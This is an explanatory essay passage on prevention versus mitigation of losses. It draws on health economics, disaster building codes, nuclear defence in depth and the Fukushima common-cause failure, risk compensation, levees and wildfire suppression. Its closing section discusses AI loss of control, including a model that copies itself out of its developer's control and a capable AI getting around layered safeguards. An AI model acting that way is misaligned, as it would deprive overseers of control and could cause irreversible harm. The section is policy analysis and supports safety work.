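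Ruinous losses also change the calculation. A family with $100,000 might face a 20% chance of losing $90,000. For $5,000 it can buy either prevention, which halves the chance of the loss, or mitigation, which halves its size. On average it ends up with $86,000 either way. But if the loss happens, the family has $5,000 left with prevention and $50,000 with mitigation, so a cautious family would choose mitigation.

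*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* finds that people who are more averse to risk always spend more on reducing the size of a loss, when they can also save. They spend more on reducing its probability only if that probability is small enough. Money spent on prevention leaves a person even poorer if the loss still happens, as it often will when the loss is likely. This matters less for rare disasters, so caution can favour preventing them. Prevention may also be the only useful choice when no affordable measure would make the loss survivable.

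### Preventive care and treatment

Medicine allows a broad comparison, because researchers have calculated the cost-effectiveness of hundreds of treatments and preventive measures. They usually divide the extra cost by the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) gained. One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. A measure that costs $50,000 and gives someone two more years in full health costs $25,000 per QALY.

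*Does Preventive Care Save Money?* (Cohen, Neumann and Weinstein, 2008) collected such ratios from 599 published studies. A passage by Russell in *An Obituary*, a blog post from the American think tank NCPA, gives the totals as 279 ratios for prevention and 1,221 for treatment. Fewer than 20% of the preventive measures saved more money than they cost, and the share was similar for treatments. The two sets of ratios also had much the same spread, from excellent value to very poor. Cohen and colleagues concluded that prevention and treatment offered roughly equal opportunities for efficient spending.

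Neumann and Cohen (2008), in *Reducing Cardiovascular Disease*, called the belief that prevention saves money an "enduring" myth. They were objecting to a claim that politicians often made, but saving money is an odd test for prevention. Few people would reject a cancer treatment because it costs more than it saves. Prevention should be judged by how much health the money buys, and many preventive measures do well by that standard.

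A later review, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Preventive Health Care* (2021), found that about 20% of preventive measures save money and another 60% cost less than $100,000 per QALY. Another 10% cost between $100,000 and $1 million per QALY, and the remaining 10% cost more or worsen health. The review's costs are in 2006 dollars, so it probably relies on many of the same studies and should not count as independent confirmation.

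The 2008 study by Cohen and colleagues compared a large group of preventive measures with a large group of treatments, often for different diseases. For a given disease, prevention could be far better or far worse than treatment. The Skeptical OB's *An ounce of prevention is worth … only an ounce of cure*, a doctor's blog post, misreads the result to mean that preventing a disease costs about as much as treating it.

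The review's conclusion also carried the qualification "at least as reflected in the literature we reviewed". That literature depends on what researchers choose to study, and they have little reason to calculate the value of something every rich country already has, such as clean water. Some measures classed as preventive in medicine, including screening, also begin working only after a disease has started. Even so, the review is good evidence against moving money from treatment to prevention as a general policy. A health service would gain more by moving money from poor measures of either kind to good ones.

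### Building for disasters

The best-known figures for disasters come from *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a set of fact sheets from the National Institute of Building Sciences, which the US Congress chartered. In the title, "mitigation" has the disaster planners' sense of work done before the event.

| Work before a disaster | Cost | Estimated benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following recent building codes instead of those from about 1990 | $1.2 billion a year | $13 billion a year | 11:1 |
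| Making new buildings stronger than the codes require | $4 billion a year | $16 billion a year | 4:1 |
| Strengthening existing private buildings | $520 billion | $2,200 billion | 4:1 |
| Strengthening utilities and transport, in selected cases | $0.6 billion | $2.5 billion | 4:1 |
| Federal grants since 1995 | $27 billion | $160 billion | 6:1 |

The cost for building codes is the sum of the institute's figures for floods, wind and earthquakes. The table fits diminishing returns, since meeting the code has a much higher ratio than going beyond it. For hurricane-resistant homes, the institute strengthened the design until a further improvement would no longer pay for itself. This is the same stopping rule as in Ehrlich and Becker's model.

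The National Institute of Building Sciences (2018) counts construction and long-term maintenance as costs. It counts avoided future losses as benefits, including property damage, the expense of living elsewhere, business interruption, deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. These benefits are forecasts rather than records of actual disasters, so the results depend on several assumptions.

EESI's *It's Payback Time*, from an American environmental policy organisation, reports that the institute now assumes a building lasts 75 years, up from 50. The institute also adopted a more advanced flood model and began to count savings in the cost of running insurance. ENR's *Federal Grant Hazard Mitigation Benefit-Cost Ratio Is 6:1*, an article in a construction magazine, notes that the ratio for federal grants was 4:1 in the institute's 2005 study. At least part of the increase to 6:1 could therefore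 come from the new methods rather than from better projects.

The discount rate, which determines how much a future saving is worth today, can matter even more. Avoiding a $1 loss every year for 75 years is worth about $30 today at a rate of 3%, but about $14 at 7%. A project with a ratio of 6:1 at 3% would have a ratio of about 3:1 at 7%. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) uses a rate based on the cost of borrowing for its 6:1 grant figure, while federal rules set a rate of 7%. The institute asks whether the federal rate makes economic and ethical sense.

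The estimated benefit of some measures depends heavily on the value that analysts put on people's lives and health. Federal grants for protection against wind cost $13.6 billion and have an estimated benefit of $70 billion, but $62 billion of that, or 89%, comes from avoiding deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The remaining $8 billion would not cover the cost. Saving lives is the main purpose of a storm shelter, so it belongs in the estimate, but "$5 saved for every $1" does not mean that taxpayers get $5 back. The estimated benefit of hurricane requirements in building codes, by contrast, is entirely financial and is 10 times their cost.

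Some of the study's sponsors had an interest in the result. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019) names the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, among the funders of earlier editions. Another funder was an insurance industry institute whose standard for hurricane-resistant homes the study recommends. These interests are a reason to want an independent check, though they don't make the figures wrong.

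The ratios also do not show that prevention is better than mitigation in the engineer's sense. Nobody can prevent a hurricane, so if its arrival is the loss event, shutters, strong roofs and shelters are all mitigation, even though people buy them years in advance. The institute compared these measures with doing nothing beforehand, not with spending the same money on ambulances or rebuilding.

### Voters, relief and preparedness

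In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked to elections to explain why governments don't spend more before disasters if the returns are so high. From 1985 to 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. They compared this spending with votes in more than 3,000 counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election.

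Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated that counties where preparedness spending rose by 1% over two presidential terms had about 0.105% less damage in the following term. Nationally, 1% of preparedness spending was $6.7 million and 0.105% of the damage was $49.4 million, an estimated saving of $7.37 per dollar spent over a single term. Flood defences last longer, so they added the savings from later terms, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, which brought the total to about $15 per dollar.

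The $15 figure is uncertain. The study's standard error implies that the saving over one term could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. Some states also contributed to the projects, so each federal dollar may have bought more than a dollar's worth of work. On the other hand, the damage figures cover only property and crops, and preparedness may have saved lives as well. Healy and Malhotra point out that $15 is an average. If the government had already chosen the most urgent projects, the next one would achieve less.

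Voters might overlook preparedness partly because they cannot see the disasters it prevents. A family that receives a cheque after a flood knows who sent it, but one whose house stays dry behind a new levee may not know the levee made any difference.

But Healy and Malhotra's own results suggest another reason, which is that voters may prefer receiving money themselves to having it spent on public works, whether before or after a disaster. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief that helped a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, and only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

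Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should give priority to preventing disasters, and 20% chose relief afterwards. Respondents still favoured prevention after reading arguments for relief, and they preferred imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention. Ballot measures to fund disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

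The two studies can be reconciled, because people can sincerely want prevention without knowing whether their president paid for any. In a survey, they are told what the imaginary governor did. They also don't have to pay for the prevention they support in a survey, though the ballot measures suggest that many people mean it. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research on American state legislators, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than preparedness.

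Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Money Isn't Everything* found that receiving aid after a disaster in Brazil did little to increase people's trust in politicians. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez argue in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* that preparation can win votes. They studied a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages. A programme like this has the advantage of being visible in people's own homes.

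A disaster can make prevention visible for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees before the storm. Governments may even overspend on prevention that people notice. Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the September 2001 attacks as an example.

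Private owners have their own reasons to spend too little. ENR notes that developers pay for stronger buildings but tenants get most of the benefit. Kunreuther and Muermann (2007) show that people underinvest in precautions that also protect others, such as a sprinkler that protects the flat next door. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted in Healthcare Economist, warn that insurance also usually discourages prevention if the insurer cannot observe what its customers do. An insurer that can observe this, as boiler insurers did by sending inspectors, can charge careful customers less.

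### Whether one ratio can cover every hazard

A pound is sixteen ounces, so Franklin's proverb, taken literally, implies a return of 16 to 1. Healy and Malhotra's $15 is close to this only by coincidence. The medical studies suggest that prevention and treatment are roughly equal, and the disaster studies measure something else, so the present evidence doesn't support any general ratio.

Ehrlich and Becker's model gives a more basic reason to doubt that the ratio is fixed. If the next dollar spent on a measure would return much more than a dollar, people have spent too little on that measure so far. As they spend more, the ratio falls, and at the best mix the last dollar of prevention and the last dollar of mitigation each return one dollar. A ratio of 11:1 for building codes is a good argument for adopting them in a town without them, but it does not show that the town should then make every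 building stronger than the codes require.

With better data, researchers could estimate a ratio for one hazard in one kind of place. For floods, they could follow four groups of similar towns: one with new flood defences, one with a better rescue service, one with both, and one with neither. They would need all four groups because each measure changes the value of the other. A government that could not afford to help every town at once could choose the order by lottery, so that the towns at greatest risk did not all end up in the same group. The researchers would then record every cost, whoever paid it, and all the harm from later floods, including deaths. Serious floods are rare in any one town, so the study might need hundreds of towns and several decades.

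## Whether protective measures add up or weaken one another

In Ehrlich and Becker's model, a second safety measure is worth less than the first but never makes the first less effective. Real measures can weaken one another, because people who feel protected may take more risks or neglect the protection they already have. One event may also disable several measures at once. A plant, road or town can therefore be less safe than a list of its safeguards suggests.

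### The five levels of defence in depth

Nuclear engineers have developed defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection, further than anyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international nuclear safety standards, divides the layers into five levels. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes them roughly as follows:

| Level | Aim | Main means |
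|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design; careful construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring the plant back to normal | Control systems and monitoring |
| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling and other safety systems; accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents that go beyond the design | Extra equipment; trained staff who improvise if necessary |
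| 5 | Limit the harm from radioactive material that escapes | Off-site emergency response, such as evacuation |

If a melted core is the loss event, levels 1 to 3 are prevention and level 5 is mitigation. Level 4 includes both, because the staff try to save the core and, if they can't, try to keep the radioactive material inside the containment building.

Early plants generally had only the first three levels. Regulators and operators added the others as they learned more about severe accidents, including those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The IAEA still gives priority to prevention, because a plant generally performs worse once it has left normal conditions, which makes later measures less effective and less predictable. But it doesn't let operators neglect one level because another is strong. For example, they can't justify running a reactor with broken emergency cooling by pointing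 to a sound containment building, or use a good plan for severe accidents to make up for a poor design.

Levels of protection add up only if they are independent, meaning that a failure at one level does not weaken the next. The IAEA warned in 1996 that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the equipment for dealing with it. Its remedies include putting duplicate systems in separate places and using different types of equipment for the same job.

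### The Swiss cheese model

Hospitals and airlines also rely on layers of protection, though more of their layers are people and procedures. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human error* (2000), compared each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. The holes are weaknesses, which keep opening, closing and moving. An accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through. According to Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, Reason developed the model over about ten years, and his colleague John Wreathall directly influenced it.

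Reason attributed the holes to two kinds of problem. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing and unreliable alarms, come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and others, and may go unnoticed for years. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed.

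The picture became so popular that the safety expert Ron Westrum, quoted in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, remembered six speakers in a row showing it at one conference. The diagram can make layers look more independent than they are, because the easiest way to read it is the article's, in which holes open and close at random and line up by chance. Cutting a hospital's night staff, for example, can weaken two layers at once, because a tired nurse may misread a label while the colleague who would normally check the dose is busy with another patient. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off successive safety systems, so one group of people removed several technical layers.

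### What a shared cause does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose something goes wrong at a plant once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. Three layers of protection can stop it from causing harm, and each layer fails one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, the rate of harm is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years

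Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. Each layer still fails one time in ten. That 10% now consists of a 1% chance that all three fail together and a 9% chance that the layer fails for reasons of its own. The chance that nothing stops the accident is roughly the chance of the shared failure plus the chance of three separate ones:

0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) ≈ 0.0107

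Multiplying by the 0.1 accidents a year gives about 0.00107 harmful accidents a year, or one about every 930 years. Harm is more than ten times as frequent as before, although testing each layer separately would show the same failure rate.

Engineers call this kind of event a common-cause failure, and they call the shared fraction the beta factor. The table shows how the average time between harmful accidents changes with the beta factor.

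| Share of failures that strike every layer | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 1% | 5,100 years | 9,100 years |
| 10% | 930 years | 990 years |

With a shared fraction of 10%, a fourth layer adds only about 60 years to the average interval, because the common cause disables it too. Even a hundred such layers could not raise the average above 1,000 years. Keeping the original three layers but halving the shared fraction to 5% would raise it to about 1,700 years, so finding and removing shared causes helps far more than adding another layer.

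The model is crude because a real cause may disable two layers but not the third. The shared fraction is also hard to know beforehand. The IAEA lists common causes, safety culture and software reliability among things that are difficult to express as probabilities.

Independent layers are also easier to test than a single safeguard that is equally reliable. If a layer may fail one time in ten, engineers can measure its failure rate in a few dozen or a few hundred trials. To match three of these layers, a single safeguard would have to fail only once in a thousand uses, and engineers would need thousands of trials to confirm that.

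### The flood at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had several sources of electricity, but they were less independent of one another than they seemed. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* describes what happened to each source on 11 March 2011.

Seven power lines connected the plant's six reactors to the grid. Six of the lines ran to the same substation, and some shared pylons. The earthquake cut off all seven. One falling pylon, for example, took down both lines that supplied Units 5 and 6. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but they still needed cooling.

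The plant also had 13 emergency diesel generators. One was out of service for inspection, and the other 12 started as designed. Then the tsunami arrived, at a height that TEPCO, the plant's owner, estimated at about 13 metres. In the previous decade TEPCO had prepared the seawater pumps for a wave of about 6 metres. The flood left only one generator working, at Unit 6.

Units 2 and 4 each had one generator that did not share all the weaknesses of the others. These generators used air for cooling instead of seawater, and they stayed dry because they stood on the ground floor of another building. But the flood disabled the basement switchboards that distributed their electricity. It also disabled the batteries and their equipment in Units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3's batteries survived the flood but ran down after about two days.

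The design of the emergency power supply formally met the IAEA's requirement that it keep working after any single failure, but nobody had systematically checked how one flood would affect all the equipment together. A warning had come in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe flooded a generator room at Unit 1.

The IAEA concluded that the tsunami caused a common failure of the first three levels of defence. Level 4 depended too heavily on the electricity that the plant had lost. Fire engines could pump water into a reactor only if its pressure was low, and the staff needed battery power and compressed gas to open the valves that would lower it. Unit 1 had a cooling system that could run without electricity for about ten hours, but the operators had closed its valves shortly before the flood to stop the reactor from cooling too quickly, and afterwards they had no power to reopen them.

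The reactors also endangered one another. Hydrogen from the damaged core of Unit 3 travelled through shared ventilation pipes and exploded in Unit 4, which had no fuel in its reactor. The pipes were part of the system for relieving pressure in the containment, so equipment meant to limit an accident at one reactor spread it to another.

A shared belief had also weakened the social measures. In *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*, Gil quotes the IAEA's finding that people in Japan widely assumed an accident of this size was unthinkable. Operators accepted the assumption, and neither regulators nor the government challenged it. This confidence in prevention had left Japan underprepared to mitigate such an accident. In 2007 an IAEA review team had found that the country had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, because officials considered preventive measures sufficient.

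### What regulators added afterwards

Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to prepare a three-phase response to extreme events. Staff would first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally supplies from regional centres. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International dates the order to 12 March 2012, and the NRC's *Mitigating Strategies* gave plants until the end of 2016 to comply. The NRC later wrote the requirements into its general regulations.

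American plants already owned some portable equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response* explains that companies bought it after the September 2001 attacks because nobody could predict which parts of a plant an aircraft would destroy. This is close to Wildavsky's case for resilience, since a portable generator is useful after many different accidents.

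Portable equipment is independent only if it survives the accident and the staff can use it. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2014), an American group critical of the industry, objected that the equipment would be stored in unmonitored sheds on the same site as the reactors. It also criticised the plan for the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts for assuming that someone would have lowered the reactor's pressure enough for small pumps to work, and that the instruments would still be reliable. Neither assumption had held at Fukushima when the staff most needed it to.

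The same group's *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* acknowledges that the NRC required equipment to be stored in places the accident was unlikely to affect. Whether a shed meets that requirement depends on the hazard. A shed on high ground may be safe from a flood and still collapse in an earthquake. Equipment from a regional centre is less likely to be damaged by the same event as the plant, but it takes longer to arrive.

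### Scott Sagan on redundancy

Extra layers can also create new problems. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), when many people wanted nuclear plants to hire more guards after the September 2001 attacks. He accepted that backups often help, but disputed the assumption that adding more always makes a system safer.

One of his concerns was that a new component can itself start an accident. An additional guard, for example, might help a thief instead of stopping one. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a plant with 50 guards has about a 5% chance of employing at least one who would, and a plant with 100 guards has almost a 10% chance. The zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor is an example of the same problem in equipment. Hendershot similarly advises designers to treat every new safety feature as a change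 that could introduce or increase a hazard.

Sagan also thought that people may take less care when they know somebody else is responsible too. In 1994, two American fighter pilots over northern Iraq shot down two US Army helicopters, killing 26 people. The lead pilot had wrongly identified the helicopters as Iraqi. His wingman was supposed to check the identification but had not positively identified them. The wingman gave an ambiguous reply over the radio, and the lead pilot took it as confirmation.

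Backups can also encourage an organisation to operate closer to the limit. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Managers kept approving flights partly because a second seal behind the first made the damage seem acceptable. But the cold on the morning of *Challenger*'s last launch made both seals too stiff to work properly.

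A good safety record can similarly lead people to relax precautions. Leveson writes that managers of the Titan rocket programme cut back on safety engineering during operations, partly because they thought they no longer needed it. In 1999 a Titan launch left an $800 million satellite in a useless orbit. The programme's risk analysis had rated the preparation of software constants, one of the critical factors, as low risk because it had caused no trouble before.

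These cases show that redundancy can backfire, but not how often. Investigators study accidents in which a backup failed or caused harm, while a backup that works may leave only a maintenance record, as when fuses blew on the Therac-20.

Inspectors would also have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose one inspector finds 90% of faults and misses 10%. Two independent inspectors who worked equally well would together miss only 1%. If each relaxed and found just 80%, they would together miss 4%, still less than one careful inspector would. Adding the second inspector would make things worse only if each found fewer than about 68% of faults, or if they tended to miss the same ones.

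### Whether drivers take back the benefit

Drivers may also respond to protection by taking more risks, as Viscusi thought parents did with safety caps. The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential claim about this risk compensation in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). The paper examined the American rules that made seat belts and other equipment standard in new cars in the 1960s.

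Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died without the rules, and found that the actual number was no lower. His data over time suggested that deaths among car occupants had fallen, but pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents had risen. He concluded that drivers had responded to the extra protection by driving less carefully, which had cancelled virtually all of the benefit.

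If Peltzman was right, NHTSA's totals of lives saved by vehicle equipment are far too high. But his conclusion depended on predicting what would have happened without the rules, and other researchers disputed his model. In 1984 John Graham and Steven Garber showed that plausible changes to his equations could change the result to a reduction in deaths. Peltzman had identified a possible effect that safety engineers often ignored, but his data were not enough to determine its size.

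The economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav had better data for *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They had figures on belt use for every American state from 1983 to 1997, and the states had passed their laws at different times. Simply comparing belt use with deaths would have been misleading because careful drivers are more likely to wear belts, so Cohen and Einav focused on the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

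If seat belts make people drive more recklessly, more pedestrians and cyclists should be hurt, because they face the added danger without the belts' protection. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence of this, but they did find that belts saved fewer lives than NHTSA had estimated. Some of the gap could have arisen because the most dangerous drivers still refused to buckle up. A law that persuaded only the more careful drivers would have saved fewer lives than a simple calculation predicted.

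Drivers would also have to crash about 82% more often to lose the benefit of a seat belt that reduces their risk of dying in a crash by 45%, because the belt leaves 55% of the original risk (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). A much smaller change in driving could still hurt pedestrians. Riskier driving may therefore cancel only part of the benefit for people with the protection while making everyone else less safe.

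Evidence on other equipment gives more support to Peltzman's idea. In an experiment with Munich taxis in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without them, and observers saw their drivers taking more risks. James Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) offers an explanation, concluding that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, when it affects how they carry out the task, when they have something to gain from changing their behaviour, and when they are free to change it. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, and a taxi driver earns more by driving faster, whereas few drivers ever think about a collapsible steering column.

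Reviews of particular measures often find little compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues, reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and two supported it. The available evidence suggests that people compensate for some measures and not others, and usually lose only part of the benefit. It gives little reason to assume that every safety device loses the same share of its benefit.

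### Building behind levees

A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off nearby land, can increase the number of people in danger even if nobody behaves recklessly. The American geographer Gilbert White wrote in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945) that floods are "acts of God" but that "flood losses are largely acts of man". The US federal government had begun a large programme of dams and levees in the 1930s, and White worried that such protection would encourage people to build on flood plains, where a flood too big for the levee would then do more damage. Later geographers called this the levee effect.

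Suppose a river floods 100 houses once every ten years, or an average of ten houses a year. A levee reduces the floods to one in a hundred years, and the average falls to one house a year. If people then build on the land because it is safer, until there are 500 houses, the average rises to five a year. The levee has still halved the average damage, but each flood now hits 500 families at once instead of 100. Rescuers, hospitals and insurers may find one such flood much harder to cope with than several smaller ones.

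In this example, the levee's whole benefit would be lost only if it led people to build 900 more houses. Even then, the families might have gained something from living there, such as shorter commutes. A full account of a levee's value would include those gains, though they would do little to console people who had never been told about the remaining risk.

National data partly support White's concern. In *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023), Meng Ding, Peirong Lin and colleagues studied urban growth on American flood plains before and after levee construction. They found that growth sped up more behind the levees than in the surrounding counties. Comparing the two helps separate the levees' influence from general growth, though towns may also have built levees where they already expected to expand. They also found that the effect later reversed,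 so a levee does not inevitably attract enough building to undo its benefits.

Government policy can affect whether protective measures strengthen or weaken one another. American flood maps generally do not treat land behind a levee as a high-risk area if the levee meets the federal standard of protecting against a flood with a 1% chance of happening in any year. Federal mortgage rules therefore do not require owners there to buy flood insurance. Yet a flood with a 1% yearly chance has about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage. By removing the insurance requirement, the levee, a technical measure, can weaken a social measure that would have helped families recover.

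### Putting out small wildfires

Putting out wildfires can make later ones more severe, even if people remain just as careful. In many dry American forests, frequent small fires used to burn away undergrowth and young trees. When crews put these fires out, that fuel builds up. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of controlling every fire by ten o'clock on the morning after someone reported it.

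*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change and fuel accumulation* (2024), by Mark Kreider and colleagues, adds another explanation. Crews can stop fires most easily in mild weather, so a larger share of the remaining fires burn in hot, dry and windy conditions. The researchers call this suppression bias, and it would occur even if fuel did not build up.

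For example, suppose 90 fires start in mild conditions and 10 in extreme ones. If crews stop 95% of the mild fires and 40% of the extreme ones, 4.5 mild fires and 6 extreme fires escape on average. Extreme fires are then 57% of the fires that escape, up from 10% of those that started. The bias alone makes the average escaped fire worse, but it doesn't make firefighting harmful overall, because 6 extreme fires escape instead of 10. Suppression does more harm than good only if the damage it causes later, such as by letting fuel build up, outweighs the damage it prevents now.

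Kreider and his colleagues used a computer simulation to separate the effects of fire suppression from those of fuel build-up and climate change. Over a human lifetime, the suppression bias had larger simulated effects than either fuel build-up or climate change alone. The result depends on their assumptions about how well crews control different fires, and a simulation cannot show how much of the damage in a real wildfire came from earlier firefighting.

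They recommend letting more fires burn under mild and moderate conditions where this is safe, which would leave less fuel for later fires. However, smoke harms people's health, and a fire can escape when the weather changes. Near a town, crews may have to put out a small fire immediately and remove the fuel in other ways.

### When a mix of measures is really independent

Combining equipment with rules and training can make safeguards more independent, because machines and people often fail for different reasons. In one of Hendershot's examples, a lawn mower has a metal deck that covers the blade and a switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle, and training teaches the user to wear steel-toed shoes. If the switch breaks, the deck and shoes still work. But an impatient user may tape down the switch and also ignore the advice about shoes, so those two protections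 can fail from a common cause.

A social measure counts as another layer only if it can protect people after the technical measure has failed. Testing a smoke alarm every month makes the alarm more reliable, but the test cannot help anyone if the alarm fails during a fire. A neighbour who sees the smoke and wakes the family is another layer, because the neighbour can do this even if the alarm fails.

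Different types of measure are not independent if they depend on the same person, budget or belief. At Bhopal, the managers of one declining plant were responsible for maintaining many kinds of safeguard. The Therac-25 relied on one computer both to control the beam and to catch errors in controlling it. An outside inspector, such as those employed by boiler insurers, can add more independence if the inspector has separate information and can require changes. A regulator who accepts an operator's assurance that a disaster is impossible adds much less.

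Inspectors could partly measure whether safeguards fail independently by recording which ones fail together, since separate totals for each safeguard would not show this. Suppose they visit 1,000 factories and find locked exits in 100 and disabled sprinklers in 100. If the two problems were unrelated, about ten factories would have both. If 50 have both, five times as many as expected, the inspectors should look for a reason, such as managers who neglect safety in general.

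Routine records cannot show a common cause of failure that has not yet occurred. At Fukushima, all 12 available generators started after the earthquake, and ordinary tests would not have shown what a tsunami could do to them. Engineers therefore also need to list what each safeguard depends on, including its location, power supply, instruments and staff. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) describes how to check the measures at each of the five levels against the ways safety functions could fail. The check has to include shared locations and supplies, because a plant could pass a check for completeness and still have too much of its equipment in one basement. Realistic drills can test some of these dependencies, for example by having staff work without the control room's instruments.

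To study how people respond to a safety device, researchers have to record exposure and behaviour as well as whether the device works. They should also count harm to people outside the protected group, such as pedestrians, and collect data for long enough to let behaviour change. For a levee, this could take decades, because people may keep building behind it long after it is finished.

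## Advanced AI and harms that cannot be undone

A town can learn from a flood because most residents survive it and can rebuild. Mitigation and learning from accidents both depend on someone being left to carry out the rescue, find the cause and try again. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm so great that nobody would get a second attempt. If they are right, experience with fires, cars and reactors may be a poor guide to making AI safe.

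These researchers are mainly concerned with general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and answer questions in many fields, and with agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. People could use these systems to attack computer networks or help make biological weapons. Developers could also lose control of a system. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

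### Which harms are irreversible

The deaths at Bhopal could not be undone, but other chemical companies could still reduce their stocks of toxic material afterwards. Publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is itself irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies, though people may be able to repair the harm the copies cause.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list three outcomes from which humanity could not recover: extinction, a collapse that permanently destroys people's ability to restore a viable civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The third could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous.

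They also set a high standard of proof. People live in many places and very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to stop the disaster, survive it or adapt to it would fail. Evidence that AI can do serious damage supports only one step of that argument.

People can learn from a disaster only if they survive it. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. If people survive and halve the risk after each disaster, the yearly risk falls to 5% after the first and 2.5% after the second. If the first disaster is final, nobody can make those improvements, and the chance of avoiding disaster for 20 years is about 12%. Reducing the yearly risk to 1% at the start would raise that chance to about 82%. People could still learn from near misses, if any happened before the disaster.

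### Whether partial measures help

Jason Crawford expects AI to become safe much as cities and roads did, through many measures that are each incomplete. Writing for The Roots of Progress, he criticises people in AI safety who dismiss any proposal that would not withstand the most powerful AI imaginable, an all-or-nothing approach he considers counterproductive.

Crawford also gives the main reasons for it. Half-measures can create false confidence, weaknesses often stay hidden until a disaster, and the disaster may be too severe to learn from. Cities, by contrast, were able to learn from many great fires that they needed better water supplies and unlocked exits.

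Partial measures can be useful even if nobody would survive a failure, because each one can make failure less likely. But a sufficiently capable AI might get around all of them. Its capability would then be a common cause of their failure, and adding more measures that stop only weaker systems would not help.

A measure that works only on weaker systems may be worth having, because those systems can also do harm. It becomes dangerous if it leads developers to believe that they can safely build more powerful systems. Crawford's critics therefore have good reason to ask which systems a measure has stopped in tests, but not to reject every measure that has limits.

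### Preparing for prevention to fail

If mitigation could not make a loss survivable, only spending on prevention is useful, but people seldom know in advance which failures will be survivable.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accepts that prevention matters most for existential risk, which is risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, but considers it insufficient. AI companies' safety policies describe how they will test models and when they will withhold them, but include much less about how companies and governments would work together if those precautions failed. Even if prevention worked 99% of the time, there would be about a 63% chance of it failing at least once across 100 separate dangerous events.

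Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in particular scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised. Mengesha concedes that organisations could file plans they are unable or unwilling to carry out. Regular drills would expose some of these plans.

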